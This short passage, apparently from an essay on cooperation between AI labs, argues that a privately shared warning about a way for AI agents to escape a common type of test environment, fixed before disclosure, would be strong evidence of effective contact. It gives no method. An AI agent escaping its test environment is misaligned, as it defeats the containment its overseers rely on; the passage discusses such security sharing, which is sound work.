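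A single private warning could be more persuasive than a year of such comparisons. If Anthropic told Moonshot about a way for agents to escape from a common type of test environment, and dated records showed that Moonshot had fixed the flaw before anyone published it, that would be clear evidence that the contact had changed something. Both companies might prefer to keep the warning secret, Anthropic because of Congress and Moonshot because of the Chinese government, so some exchanges like this may already have happened without any public record.
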